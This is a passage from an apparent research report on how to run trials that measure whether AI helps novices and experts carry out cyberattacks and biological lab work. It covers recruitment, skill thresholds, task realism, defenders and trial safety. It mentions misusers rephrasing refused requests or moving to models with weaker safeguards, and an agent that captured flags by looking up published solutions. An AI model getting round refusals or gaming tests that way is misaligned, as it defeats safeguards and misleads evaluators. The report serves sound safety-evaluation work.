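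For targets like Zero Energy, then, evaluators have little reason to recruit people to test whether human help improves the hacking itself. They still need participants to find out who can obtain the agent, set it up and keep it from refusing. Such a trial could end once the agent was working properly on the target, so it could be much shorter than RAND's eight-hour sessions. Unlike AISI's runs, it would have to keep the safeguards on, because they may be what stops most novices.

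Full trials with operators remain informative where agents fail or succeed only sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI says it might have done so with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. A trial could test whether experienced operators can get the older model to solve it, and whether novices can too. Trials could also be useful for tasks that require avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52% of evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, since the two organisations used different targets and nobody was defending Zero Energy.

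Researchers running such trials would have to separate an operator's skill from the benefit of trying again. In AISI's tests earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the industrial range Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, someone who only restarts the agent after each failure has a 66% chance of success within three tries. An operator who reached 66% in three tries would therefore have added nothing beyond the restarts. A fair trial would compare operators with an agent that restarts automatically and has the same budget. The follow-up in the university contest lacked this comparison.

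### Why the laboratory still needs people

Autonomous runs cannot yet replace a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which every participant did the bench work by hand. An agent can search databases, choose materials and write analysis software. Righetti and colleagues describe early cases in which AI directs the design of experiments and people do the physical work. The project Lukosiute supervised was done entirely on a computer, so its success does not show that she could have used the results at a bench.

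In a laboratory, the person still carries out the AI's advice, even when the AI is an agent. The agent also gets less information from each step. On a network it can read an error message within seconds and try again, but in a laboratory it may wait days for a result and then receive only what the operator noticed and reported. A novice who doesn't recognise contamination cannot report it. Each new attempt also uses up materials and several days of somebody's work.

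Agents could still change the results of laboratory trials considerably. In the DNA-assembly task, a capable agent might have prevented many of the unworkable designs, even if no one's lab skills had improved.

Automated laboratories may eventually remove some of this difference. Righetti and colleagues cite early demonstrations of AI that learns from experiments run by machines, but an ordinary novice does not have such equipment. Until that changes, researchers could study design and bench work separately. They could let agents attempt the design alone, then give every participant a working design and randomly assign half of them an AI to help at the bench.

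## Whom the participants stand for

Participants so far have mostly been students, volunteers from the general public, and employees of the organisation running the study. Unlike attackers, they have permission to do the work, a fixed time in which to do it, and no intent to cause harm. Random assignment makes the two arms of a trial comparable, but it doesn't remove these differences. They matter most when they change how much a person gains from AI, because then the measured uplift is wrong for attackers even if the trial is run perfectly.

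### Motive, persistence and practice with AI

There is little public evidence about who the attackers are. In September, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of misuse of its model Claude that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the five biology cases, all involving scientists. One scientist spent weeks on a single project. When Claude refused to help a group tied to a military research institute, the group took its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards.

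These cases show that trained people seek this kind of help, but they provide little evidence of how many novices do. According to the American radio station WDBO, Anthropic's report describes the cases as notable and novel rather than typical. Some of the scientists may also have been doing legitimate research. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether the work was linked to a weapons programme.

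Researchers have tried to give trial participants an attacker's motive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a study by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, in which non-experts wrote plans for fictional attacks. Each participant received a profile of about one page describing the attacker's life and beliefs. This may have helped people make choices in character, but someone playing a fanatic for a day or two still lacks a fanatic's reason to keep going when the work becomes tedious.

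Weak motivation among participants can make measured uplift too high or too low. Without AI, a volunteer might give up after an hour on a task for which a determined attacker would read manuals for weeks. AI then helps the volunteer more than it would help the attacker, because it makes up for the volunteer's lack of patience. But a determined attacker with AI would rephrase refused requests and check doubtful answers, so he might get more out of the model than a volunteer does.

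Active Site's volunteers were persistent by ordinary standards, attending an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. But Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and did not let them study the techniques at home, which an attacker who cared about the result would have done.

Experience with AI is harder to match because it changes from year to year. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to arms. People in the AI arm then used anywhere from almost no tokens (the fragments of text that models process) to 1.4 million. The researchers found no sign that people with more AI experience gained more in cell culture (P = 0.12), but such a test in a trial of 153 people could easily miss a real difference.

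Such experience may matter more in hacking. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic concludes that "orchestration" rather than technical skill now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. If so, a trial that sorts participants by hacking skill relies on a trait that matters less and less, and should also record how well they can direct an AI through a long operation. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could study in detail, so it probably misses attackers who hide well.

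### Where the novices end

The trials draw the line between novices and everyone else in very different places.

| Study | Participants | Rule for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees | Half experts in offensive security, half technical staff without that expertise |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 Los Alamos employees | No earlier wet-lab experience |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people from the Boston area | At most two weeks of hands-on experience in cell culture, DNA cloning or a related measurement technique |
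| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people | Skill tiers, including novices and technical participants |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* | 527 people | In biology, at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the field |

Wan and colleagues describe no skills test, so Meta seems to have grouped its volunteers by what they reported or by their jobs. RAND's summary lists its participant tiers without the cut-offs, which makes it hard for another team to recruit comparable people.

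Active Site's two-week limit is easy to copy, but it admitted a varied group. About 81% of participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, about a third from other technical fields, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. All of them could spare four hours every weekday for eight weeks. They also differed in ability, and in the control arm, participants who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

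The limit also excludes some of the people developers worry about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A biology graduate who had once spent a month growing cells fits that description but could not have joined Active Site's trial. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a large part of the group the threshold covers.

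The Amazon study's definition of a non-expert varied by type of weapon. Participants in the radiological part needed at least one college course that covered radiation, while those in the nuclear part needed no course. The study found what it calls material uplift only in the radiological part. The researchers attribute the differences between domains to the model's uneven abilities, but the eligibility rules could explain some of them, since a person who has taken a relevant course may be better able to question a model and use its answers.

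Moving the cut-off can even reverse a trial's conclusion. Suppose that a hacking trial recruits equal numbers of beginners, hobbyists and IT staff, with these invented results:

| Group | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2% | 6% | +4 points |
| Hobbyists | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
| IT staff | 80% | 85% | +5 points |

If the researchers count hobbyists as novices, novices gain 14.5 points and technical participants gain 5, so AI appears to help the unskilled most. If they count hobbyists as technical, with the same participants and the same AI, novices gain 4 points and technical participants gain 15, so AI appears to help the skilled most. In RAND's trial, the novices' larger gain on the easiest attack chain is statistically uncertain, and it might also grow, shrink or disappear under a different definition of "novice".

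### Testing skill before a trial

Researchers could measure skill directly instead of asking about it. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026), from Virginia Tech, examined how well this works. The researchers screened 269 candidates for a two-day hacking experiment on a simulated network, and 61 became participants. They compared two predictors of how far each person would get: a purpose-written capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge and the OSCP, a professional certificate earned by passing a practical hacking exam.

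Participants with the certificate got further in the experiment than those without it (P = 0.002). Scores on the skills test had a correlation of 0.344 with progress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. This means that if two participants had different scores, the higher scorer would get further roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 61 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.55.

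The test may predict progress better than this suggests, because screening removes weak candidates and any predictor looks worse among those who remain. Height, for example, hardly predicts success among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. The test also explained an additional 5.2% of the variation in progress beyond what the certificate explained.

A certificate shows that a person can hack, but many self-taught hackers have never taken the exam, so a trial can't reliably identify novices by checking who lacks one. If the trial pays novices, skilled people have a reason to understate what they know, and they can fail a skills test on purpose. Asking for a work history as well would make it harder for them to hide their skill.

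The best use of a skills test in an uplift trial is probably to record every participant's score and publish the results across the whole range of scores. Other researchers could then draw the line between novices and experts wherever their question requires. Adjusting for skill would also make estimates more precise by reducing unexplained variation. A correlation of 0.344 would remove only about 12% of that variation, so the trial would need only modestly fewer participants.

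### Who agrees to take part

Trials lose most of their candidates during recruitment. For the Amazon study, the researchers invited over 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media, and more than 2,000 registered. The researchers checked each registrant's coursework and experience by hand and ended up with 527 usable participants, about one in 13 of those invited and about a quarter of those who registered. The Virginia Tech researchers kept a similar share of their candidates (23%).

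Losing people at this stage does not bias the comparison between arms if they leave before assignment. The Amazon researchers also tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models. But the people who remain may respond to AI differently from those who left. For example, Active Site excluded anyone who refused to be randomised, as an RCT must, and this removes people who would take part only if they were sure of getting AI.

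METR has measured how serious this has become in ordinary software work, where it pays developers to do some of their tasks without AI. Some developers declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

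Suppose that 30% of people would gain 40 percentage points from AI and the other 70% would gain 10, for a true average of 19. If half of the first group refuse to join a trial because they might be assigned to the control arm, the trial will measure an average gain of about 15. METR thinks this problem affects only a minority of its developers and tasks, but the missing people are likely to be the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble an attacker skilled at directing it.

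Trials of hacking and laboratory work avoid part of this problem because researchers set the tasks, so participants can't withhold those that suit AI. Going without AI for one day, as in RAND's trial, is also easier than going without it for much of one's paid work. METR suggests addressing the problem with shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Shorter experiments would suit intrusion tasks better than laboratory tasks, which can take weeks regardless of pay.

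### Whether experts matter more than novices

Most of these trials recruit novices, on the theory that AI is most dangerous if it gives untrained people an ability they lacked. Some biosecurity commentators think experts are the group to watch instead. Experts know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and already have most of the skills a difficult project needs, so a small improvement may be enough for them to succeed.

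When every step of a task must succeed, a small improvement in an expert's skill can raise the completion rate more than a much larger improvement in a novice's. In a ten-step task, for example, an expert who passes each step 90% of the time finishes 35% of the time. If AI raises his pass rate to 95%, he finishes 60% of the time, a gain of 25 percentage points. A novice who passes each step 40% of the time finishes about one attempt in 10,000. If AI raises his pass rate to 60%, he still finishes only 0.6% of the time.

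The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt such a project, and that a country has 200 million untrained adults and 500,000 trained biologists. The country would then have, on average, 200 willing novices and 0.5 willing experts. With the gains above, AI would add about 1.2 successes among the novices and 0.125 among the experts. Novices would account for most of the added danger even though nearly all of them would still fail.

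But the reply depends on how much AI helps the novices. If it raised their pass rate at each step from 40% to 45%, the same 5-point gain as the expert's, it would add only about 0.05 successes among the 200 novices, and the lone half-expert would matter more. Settling the dispute therefore requires measuring uplift in both groups as well as counting the people in them.

The assumption that experts and novices are equally likely to attempt an attack is also doubtful. Training takes years and may filter out unstable people, but it also gives those who remain access to laboratories and materials. Some of the best-known bioterrorism cases, including Aum Shinrikyo's, involved trained people. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to a government biodefence scientist. There are too few cases to estimate with any confidence how often either group attempts an attack.

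Another argument for studying experts is that they could provide an early warning. If skilled people learn to exploit each new model first, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will notice the danger late. This is plausible for long laboratory projects, where much depends on spotting the model's mistakes. The hacking trials do not support it, since novices at Meta and RAND appeared to gain more than skilled participants, although neither difference is reliable. Active Site's data are also of little use here. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much AI helped in cell culture, but the two-week limit had already excluded everyone with much experience.

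People who can do most of the work but lack a particular piece of it may gain the most from AI. A specialist who can already finish the project saves at most some time, and a complete beginner may fail even with good advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill such gaps. Jia and colleagues hold a compatible view, that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, which many graduates have. Trials that recruit only people with almost no experience leave out this middle group.

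### Evidence on experts

The most informative recent test of trained biologists, reported in Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, assessed written protocols. Anthropic recruited people with PhD-level training in biology but no background in biological weapons or defence, and gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

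| Protocol written by | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of a control group that had only the internet. The control group had six members, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Results from such small groups can be noisy, as when people did worse with Opus 4.6 than others had done with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had also run the Opus 4.5 trial separately and spread the 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain some of the difference.

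These results partly conflict with the idea that experts need only a little help. The biologists improved, but none produced a complete protocol. The best attempt with Mythos Preview contained two critical failures, and all but two people had at least four. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. A PhD in biology evidently did not bring these participants close to succeeding at this task, so for this argument many of them were nearer to novices than their degrees suggest.

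The biologists also seem to have added little to the model's work. Mythos Preview working alone made about as many critical failures as people did with its help, and all five of its protocols scored at or above the middle of the human range. Five runs are too few to show that the people contributed nothing, and the best human protocol had fewer critical failures than any of the model's. But if a model can write a protocol as well as a trained biologist can with its help, the biologist's advantage over a novice must come mainly from bench work, which this trial did not test.

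Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists in fields such as virology and biosecurity to probe the model. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Several thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this impression might arise partly because people struggle to spot errors outside their own field. The same problem could affect any study that relies on participants' opinions of how much AI helped, which is a reason to score finished work instead.

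As of early December 2026, no research group appears to have published a hands-on laboratory trial that compares experts with and without AI. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a DNA-cloning procedure over several rounds of real experiments, but the project tested the model's ideas and did not compare groups of people. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. In hacking, the 31 experts in Meta's 2024 study carried out the task themselves, but with a model that is now far out of date.

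Experts are expensive to recruit. In *Calling for top cyber talent*, Trinity offers security experts a flat $2,000 for about ten hours in a study of how they solve difficult problems. At that hourly rate, one expert attending every session of a trial as long as Active Site's would cost about $31,000, and 150 experts would cost $4.7 million before laboratory expenses. Biologists might accept less, but few people with a full-time research job could attend every weekday for eight weeks, however much they were paid.

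A shorter crossover trial would be more practical for experts. They vary widely in what they know, and comparing each expert's results on two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, removes much of the variation that would otherwise require a large sample. Lessons carried over from the AI task also matter less, because experts already know the basics.

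## How closely the tasks resemble real attacks

A trial with well-chosen participants can still mislead if their task differs from an attacker's. Realism is not a single quality. It has at least five parts, and a task can have some without the others:

- Skills: the task requires the same abilities as the real work.
- Sequence: the steps come in the same order, and each uses the result of the one before.
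- Feedback: the operator learns of success or failure as quickly and clearly as an attacker would.
- Time and resources: the operator has as long as an attacker, and the same money, tools and help.
- Opposition and consequences: someone tries to stop the operator, and getting caught has a cost.

A standalone CTF challenge can require a real hacking skill, but it doesn't involve the series of linked steps that RAND's attack chains and AISI's ranges do. However, AISI described its ranges in May 2026 as small, undefended networks that the attacker had already entered. Thesis9 notes that even Zero Energy had no security team watching it. AISI has also had models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own platform (a duplicate for trying out changes), with the same detection systems and defences as the live version. This target was real, but AISI had arranged the attack itself, so nobody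 risked punishment.

In biology, writing a plan for a whole project covers the full sequence of steps but doesn't test manual skill. Active Site's bench tasks required manual skill and gave some natural feedback, since poorly maintained cells die, but they covered only part of the sequence.

### Why an easier task can show less uplift

Most simplifications make a task easier and so raise the success rate in both arms, but the gap between the arms may grow or shrink.

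In a hypothetical project, operators must set up their equipment before doing the main work. Without AI, half of them manage the set-up, and 20% of those complete the main work. With AI, 40% of those who manage the set-up complete the main work. In a trial that gives everyone working equipment, the success rates will be 20% without AI and 40% with it, a gain of 20 percentage points and a ratio of 2.

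If AI doesn't help with the set-up, the true success rates for the whole project are 10% without AI and 20% with it. The trial gives the correct ratio but overstates the gain, at 20 percentage points instead of 10. If AI raises the set-up success rate from 50% to 80%, the true rates are 10% and 32%. The trial then understates both the gain (20 points instead of 22) and the ratio (2 instead of 3.2), even though it overstates the success rate in each arm. With these figures, the trial understates the gain in points only if AI raises the set-up success rate above 75%.

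The table gives the likely direction of bias for the main simplifications, compared with a real attack.

| Simplification | Measured success rate | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw certainly exists | Too high | Too high if AI copes badly with open-ended searches; too low if AI lets attackers check many targets |
| A flag confirms success | Too high | Probably too high |
| Nobody defends the network | Too high | Too high if AI makes attacks easier to notice; too low if AI makes them fast enough to beat the defenders |
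| Time is short | Too low | Too high if people without AI only need longer; too low if almost everyone fails |
| Equipment and materials are provided | Too high | Too low if AI helps a lot with getting and setting them up; otherwise too high in points |
| Tasks are separate | Too high | Too low if AI can trace faults between tasks; too high if its early errors would ruin later work |
| Outside help and home study are banned | Too low | Probably too high |

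### What a flag guarantees

Participants in a CTF know that the organisers have left a way in, whereas someone attacking a real server may be looking for a flaw that does not exist. This guarantee raises success rates because every target can be breached and participants have a reason to keep trying.

Planting a flaw in the target may help AI more than it helps people. SC Media reported on a study in which agents performed hacking tasks cheaply when they had enough direction and a clear target. They were poor at choosing which leads to pursue in depth and tended to repeat methods that had failed, whereas people were better at changing their approach. An agent with these habits would lose much of its advantage on a target that might have no flaw. The best current agents may have largely lost these habits, since two models solved Zero Energy even though AISI had not planted a route.

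But a real attacker can often choose among many targets. Suppose one server in ten has a weakness, and an operator can exploit it 40% of the time alone and 60% of the time with AI. His chance of breaking into a random server is then 4% alone and 6% with AI, a gain of 2 points instead of 20. If AI also lets him check ten servers in the time he would need to check one by hand, his chance of at least one break-in rises to 46%, a gain of 42 points over working alone. A CTF with one target guaranteed to be vulnerable would show a gain of only 20 points.

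A flag also confirms at once that an attempt has worked. In a real network, an intruder has to judge whether a file is valuable, out of date or a decoy. In *Studying Personality and Attacker Behavior in a Deceptive Multi-Stage Capture-the-Flag Environment*, Alasiri and Hasan put decoys in a simulated company network and had 20 cybersecurity students attack it. Fourteen began with an encrypted archive that nobody could have opened in the time available and spent a median of 42 minutes on it. Five of those 14 reached the second level, compared with four of the six who began elsewhere. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five, so the effect on progress is uncertain. Still, 42 minutes was a substantial loss in a session meant to last at least two hours.

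Instant confirmation of success probably inflates measured uplift because it protects people from bad advice. If a chatbot wrongly tells a novice that he has succeeded, he can see within seconds that he has no flag. CTFs would understate the uplift from a model that was good at recognising decoys, since most would give it no chance to use that skill.

Participants can also capture flags in ways that would not work in a real attack. SC Media describes an agent that found the flag on an exposed database server that was part of the test set-up. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) report that an agent captured 19 of 27 flags on a commercial practice network. They discarded the run because the agent had looked up published solutions, and they could verify only 14 of the flags. People with a search engine can also look up solutions, so a trial needs challenges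 that nobody has written about.

Time limits lower success rates. RAND's participants had eight hours, whereas real intrusions can take days or weeks. A short limit inflates measured uplift if people without AI would have finished a few days later. It hides uplift if hardly anyone can finish in time even with AI, which may have happened on RAND's harder chains.

### What a ready-made laboratory leaves out

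Active Site's participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to find premises, buy instruments, order materials or get a new laboratory running. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that participants could have established a laboratory or completed a whole project without further expertise or resources. Participants still had to do some of the planning, because they chose their own methods and materials.

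The ready-made laboratory raised success rates in both arms. Whether it made the measured uplift too high or too low depends on what would otherwise have stopped people. If most novices would fail for lack of money or premises, which a chatbot cannot supply, AI's true effect in percentage points is much smaller than the trial's estimate. If they would fail because they planned badly or could not get an instrument to work, AI might help considerably, and the trial would underestimate its effect.

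The researchers also separated the tasks and simplified some of them, especially DNA assembly. Participants received the DNA they needed for virus production, so a failed assembly did not stop them, although it would have in a continuous project. They still had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

Even people who succeeded at all three core tasks had not shown that they could combine them. In a continuous project, a fault from an early step may appear only weeks later, and the operator then has to trace it to its source. An AI would be more useful in the full project than in the separate tasks if it diagnosed such faults well, and less useful if it gave confident but wrong advice early on, because each error would waste all the work that followed.

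Participants could also submit DNA samples every day and receive the sequences within 24 hours, feedback that someone working alone would have had to arrange. Both arms benefited, but the results may have been more useful to people whose chatbot had given them a wrong design.

The bans on outside help and home study made the work harder than it would be outside the trial. The bans probably hurt the control arm more, since participants with a chatbot could still ask it for help. This may have inflated the measured uplift.

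### Adding people or software that fight back

After agents had solved all of RAND's undefended challenges, Sperisen and colleagues recommended tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. A test that every strong agent passes cannot show which agent is more dangerous or whether an operator adds anything. Partly for this reason, AISI announced plans in April for ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. It noted that its existing ranges did not penalize models for actions that would set off security alerts.

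Defenders lower success rates, but they can increase uplift or make it negative. Suppose 30% of operators without AI and 60% of those with it break into an undefended network within eight hours. Within the first hour, the figures are 1% and 40%. If defenders expel every intruder after an hour, uplift rises from 30 percentage points to 39. But if defenders stop 80% of the operators with AI, because the AI sets off many alerts, and only 30% of the others, AI lowers the success rate from 21% to 12%.

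For a fair test against human defenders, researchers have to simulate the activity of ordinary employees, because otherwise any activity on the network gives the intruder away. They also have to decide what the defenders may do and hide from them which intruders have AI. Each defender should face equal numbers of intruders with and without AI, so that an especially skilled defender does not distort the comparison.

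Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with human defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Assigning a defender to each of 157 participants for eight hours would take 1,256 hours of skilled work, or about $250,000 at the $200 an hour that Trinity offered security experts. Having each defender watch several networks at once would cost less, but an intruder might then succeed because the defender was busy with another.

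Restricting what defenders can do makes them easier to compare. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports a test in which five people with experience of analysing logs defended a network. They got all their information from one dashboard and chose their responses from a fixed list on a web form. This makes their decisions easy to record, but it leaves out the improvising that a good security team would also do.

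AI defenders are cheaper than human ones, and researchers can use the same one against every participant. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two networks for an hour at a time. Without a defender, it captured all 6 flags on the small network and 20 of the 30 on the large one. A single defending agent with control of every machine reduced both scores to zero, at a computing cost of $2.81 and $1.31 respectively. With only one machine defended, the attacker still captured 4 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 on the large one.

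The defending agents protected the large network perfectly, but they made every server unreachable, presumably even for the company's own staff. A test with defenders should therefore also check that normal services keep running.

On a more elaborate company network, the attacker still won against an Opus 4.6 defender, but it took about 12 hours instead of 4 and gained full control of 6 machines instead of 11. The comparison is between one defended session and the better of two undefended ones. In the other undefended session, some workstations crashed, and the attacker also took 6 machines. The slowdown is therefore better evidence of the defender's effect than the lower number of machines taken, though it also comes from a single defended session.

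Sperisen and colleagues also point out that attack-only tests don't measure the help that AI gives defenders. If AI raised attackers' success rate from 20% to 50%, and AI for the defenders then cut it to 25%, an attack-only test would show a rise of 30 percentage points, but the overall rise would be only 5. Researchers could measure both effects by randomly deciding whether each side gets AI.

### Lessons from watching human attackers

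Realistic networks take time to build. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that AISI worked on Zero Energy for five months and that the fastest model broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes. Human participants create further problems, which researchers who study attackers' psychology have already encountered.

*Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of studies of how mental biases affect expert hackers. In each study, 34 people carried out two attacks on simulated company networks. The researchers decided against capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) because these tend to follow known routes, involve little risk for participants and record little beyond success or failure.

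To limit the effect of practice, each study needed four networks: two versions of the scenario, each with and without the feature under test. Two developers could do most of the building in two to four weeks. Session order made no detectable difference in three of the four completed studies and affected one of five performance measures in the fourth, which is encouraging for crossover trials with experts.

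Skill varied so much that some participants would never have reached the part of the attack that interested the researchers. Guarino and colleagues therefore sent timed hints that looked like messages from the participant's own attack team. All but a handful then reached that part, though many still failed to steal the target files. In an uplift trial, such hints would shrink the measured uplift if people without AI got stuck more often, because the hints would help them more. Researchers could avoid this by using each person's progress before the first hint as the main outcome.

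Even people who know the subject well can struggle in an open-ended network. Alasiri and Hasan first tested their network on five senior doctoral students who had published at leading security venues. The students struggled to navigate it without direction, so the researchers added a video, tutorials and a survey with hints. Most security courses teach through CTFs with a single goal and concrete instructions, so students rarely practise choosing their own route.

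The incentives were also unrealistic. Participants in the main study received $50 and course credit for completing a session, and some apparently focused on finishing rather than weighing the simulated risks. Alasiri and Hasan suggest paying for achievements and penalising people who get caught, for example with lost credit or an enforced wait. This might make volunteers more careful, but they would still have much less to fear than attackers who risk prison.

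Recording the attacks was also difficult. Guarino and colleagues' logs missed some search commands, so two of their 37 behavioural measures failed, and a daylight-saving change left some records off by an hour. Alasiri and Hasan lost three of 24 sessions to set-up or logging failures. Their screen recordings showed that some participants who seemed idle were having trouble opening the terminal, and that most participants had used outside AI tools. An uplift trial that logged only commands on the test network could miss outside AI use in its control arm.

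### Which way the errors add up

Luca Righetti, a senior author of Active Site's trial, writes in a post for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effects in biology. He is mainly concerned about underestimates. A trial measures both what the model can do and how well participants use it, and many people may be slow to learn how to use it well. Other developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. In RAND's trial, refusals may also have lowered the estimate.

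Other features raise the estimate, such as the ban on outside help in Active Site's trial. Nobody has measured any of these biases, so there is no basis for assuming they cancel out. Righetti recommends treating a trial as one source of evidence among several and publishing its methods in enough detail for policymakers to interpret the result.

Researchers could also measure the biases one at a time. They could randomly assign people to work with or without AI and, separately, to a simple or fuller version of the task, such as a network with or without a defender. Detecting a difference in uplift between the two versions would take about four times as many people as detecting an uplift of the same size. For hacking, researchers should test defenders first, because their presence could reverse the result. For biology, a first test could give half of the participants a working laboratory and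 the other half the same equipment still in boxes.

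## Keeping the trials safe

A hands-on trial can injure a participant, or let a microbe or a cyberattack escape from the test environment. It can also leave participants with a lasting dangerous skill, and attackers can use details from the published results. Researchers can reduce each hazard, but doing so usually limits what they can learn from the trial. Active Site's laboratory trial is the best-documented example.

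### Injury to participants

Researchers who experiment on people normally submit their plan to an ethics board, which weighs the risks to participants against the value of the study. The review board Advarra approved Active Site's plan and all later amendments. Hong and colleagues obtained written consent from all participants and told them they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had worked. The Los Alamos pilot had a similar review. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that studies without US federal funding may not require ethics review, but they recommend it anyway because it helps establish the research as legitimate.

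Active Site's participants completed safety training online and in person before they began. They worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second of four containment levels, which is meant for moderate-risk materials. These precautions limited the study only slightly. The training may have taught both arms some good laboratory habits that an attacker working alone would have had to learn without help. The trial also excluded anyone who refused to follow the safety rules, whereas an attacker might ignore them to save time.

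Supervision takes more staff time. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend observing participants at all times, which is manageable with ten volunteers. One-to-one observation of Active Site's 153 participants would have taken more than 22,000 hours. Observers can also affect the result if they help people who are stuck, as the experts did at Los Alamos. Active Site's staff avoided this by giving no technical instruction.

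### Escape from the test environment

Beginners make mistakes, so a task needs to be safe even when people do it incorrectly. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose that no likely mistake should be able to create a hazard. This rules out a task in which two harmless materials become dangerous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them.

Active Site applied a similar principle to the whole series of tasks. Participants grew human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, worked with a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria, and produced a virus that does not cause disease. The RNA they measured was unrelated to that virus. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that the products of one could not combine with those of another into something dangerous. The drawback is that no participant had to carry a single project from beginning to end.

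In intrusion trials, the equivalent precaution is a purpose-built network with no route to real systems. Making the network realistic takes work, and Guarino and colleagues ran into several simulation problems while building testbeds for their studies of hackers. Participants can still look things up online from a separate computer. When the AI is a chatbot, this setup contains the attack well because the participant can run commands only on the test network.

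### Lasting skill

Participants in an uplift trial keep what they have learned after it ends. The simplest precaution is to test skills that many people already have. Universities teach cell culture and DNA assembly to large numbers of students, so giving the biology trial's 153 participants some practice adds little danger. Only nine of them completed all three core tasks, using a harmless virus and with much of the material supplied. Similarly, RAND's cyber trial had 157 participants, while picoCTF, a hacking-education platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, has more than a million registered users.

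The precaution works less well for rare skills. A trial of the step that stops most trained people would be especially informative about danger, but it would also teach that step to anyone who succeeded. Researchers could recruit people who already have the skill, but would then learn little about whether AI helps others acquire it.

Access to an unusually permissive AI is a related concern. Active Site's participants could use its models only during study hours, on laptops and phones supplied by the study, and the researchers recorded their chats and searches, so nobody could use the models unobserved for another project. However, people who know that researchers can read their questions may ask more cautiously than an attacker would, which could reduce the measured uplift.

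### Publication of useful details

An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the design of Active Site's trial, assessed the risks of publishing the results and approved their publication. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI developers), each had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. Still, the board's approval would have been more independent without the funders' representatives, since AI developers have an interest in the results of such a trial.

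Because the tasks were harmless, the team could publish a great deal, including the success criteria, statistical plan and analysis code. A more realistic trial would be harder to publish in such detail, so outsiders would be less able to check it.

For sensitive studies, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends leaving the dangerous details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which would then contribute a statement to the report. Readers would still have to trust the third party's judgement, but they would no longer depend entirely on the developer's. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed similarly proposed advisory boards, with different readers getting different levels of detail.

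Secrecy often goes further than safety requires. Another interviewee complained that developers' reports can leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they planned a project or took a multiple-choice exam. Readers need these details to interpret the result, and publishing them would not help an attacker. A third interviewee said that researchers can secure the right to publish in their contracts. This may be difficult when they depend on the developer for access to its models.

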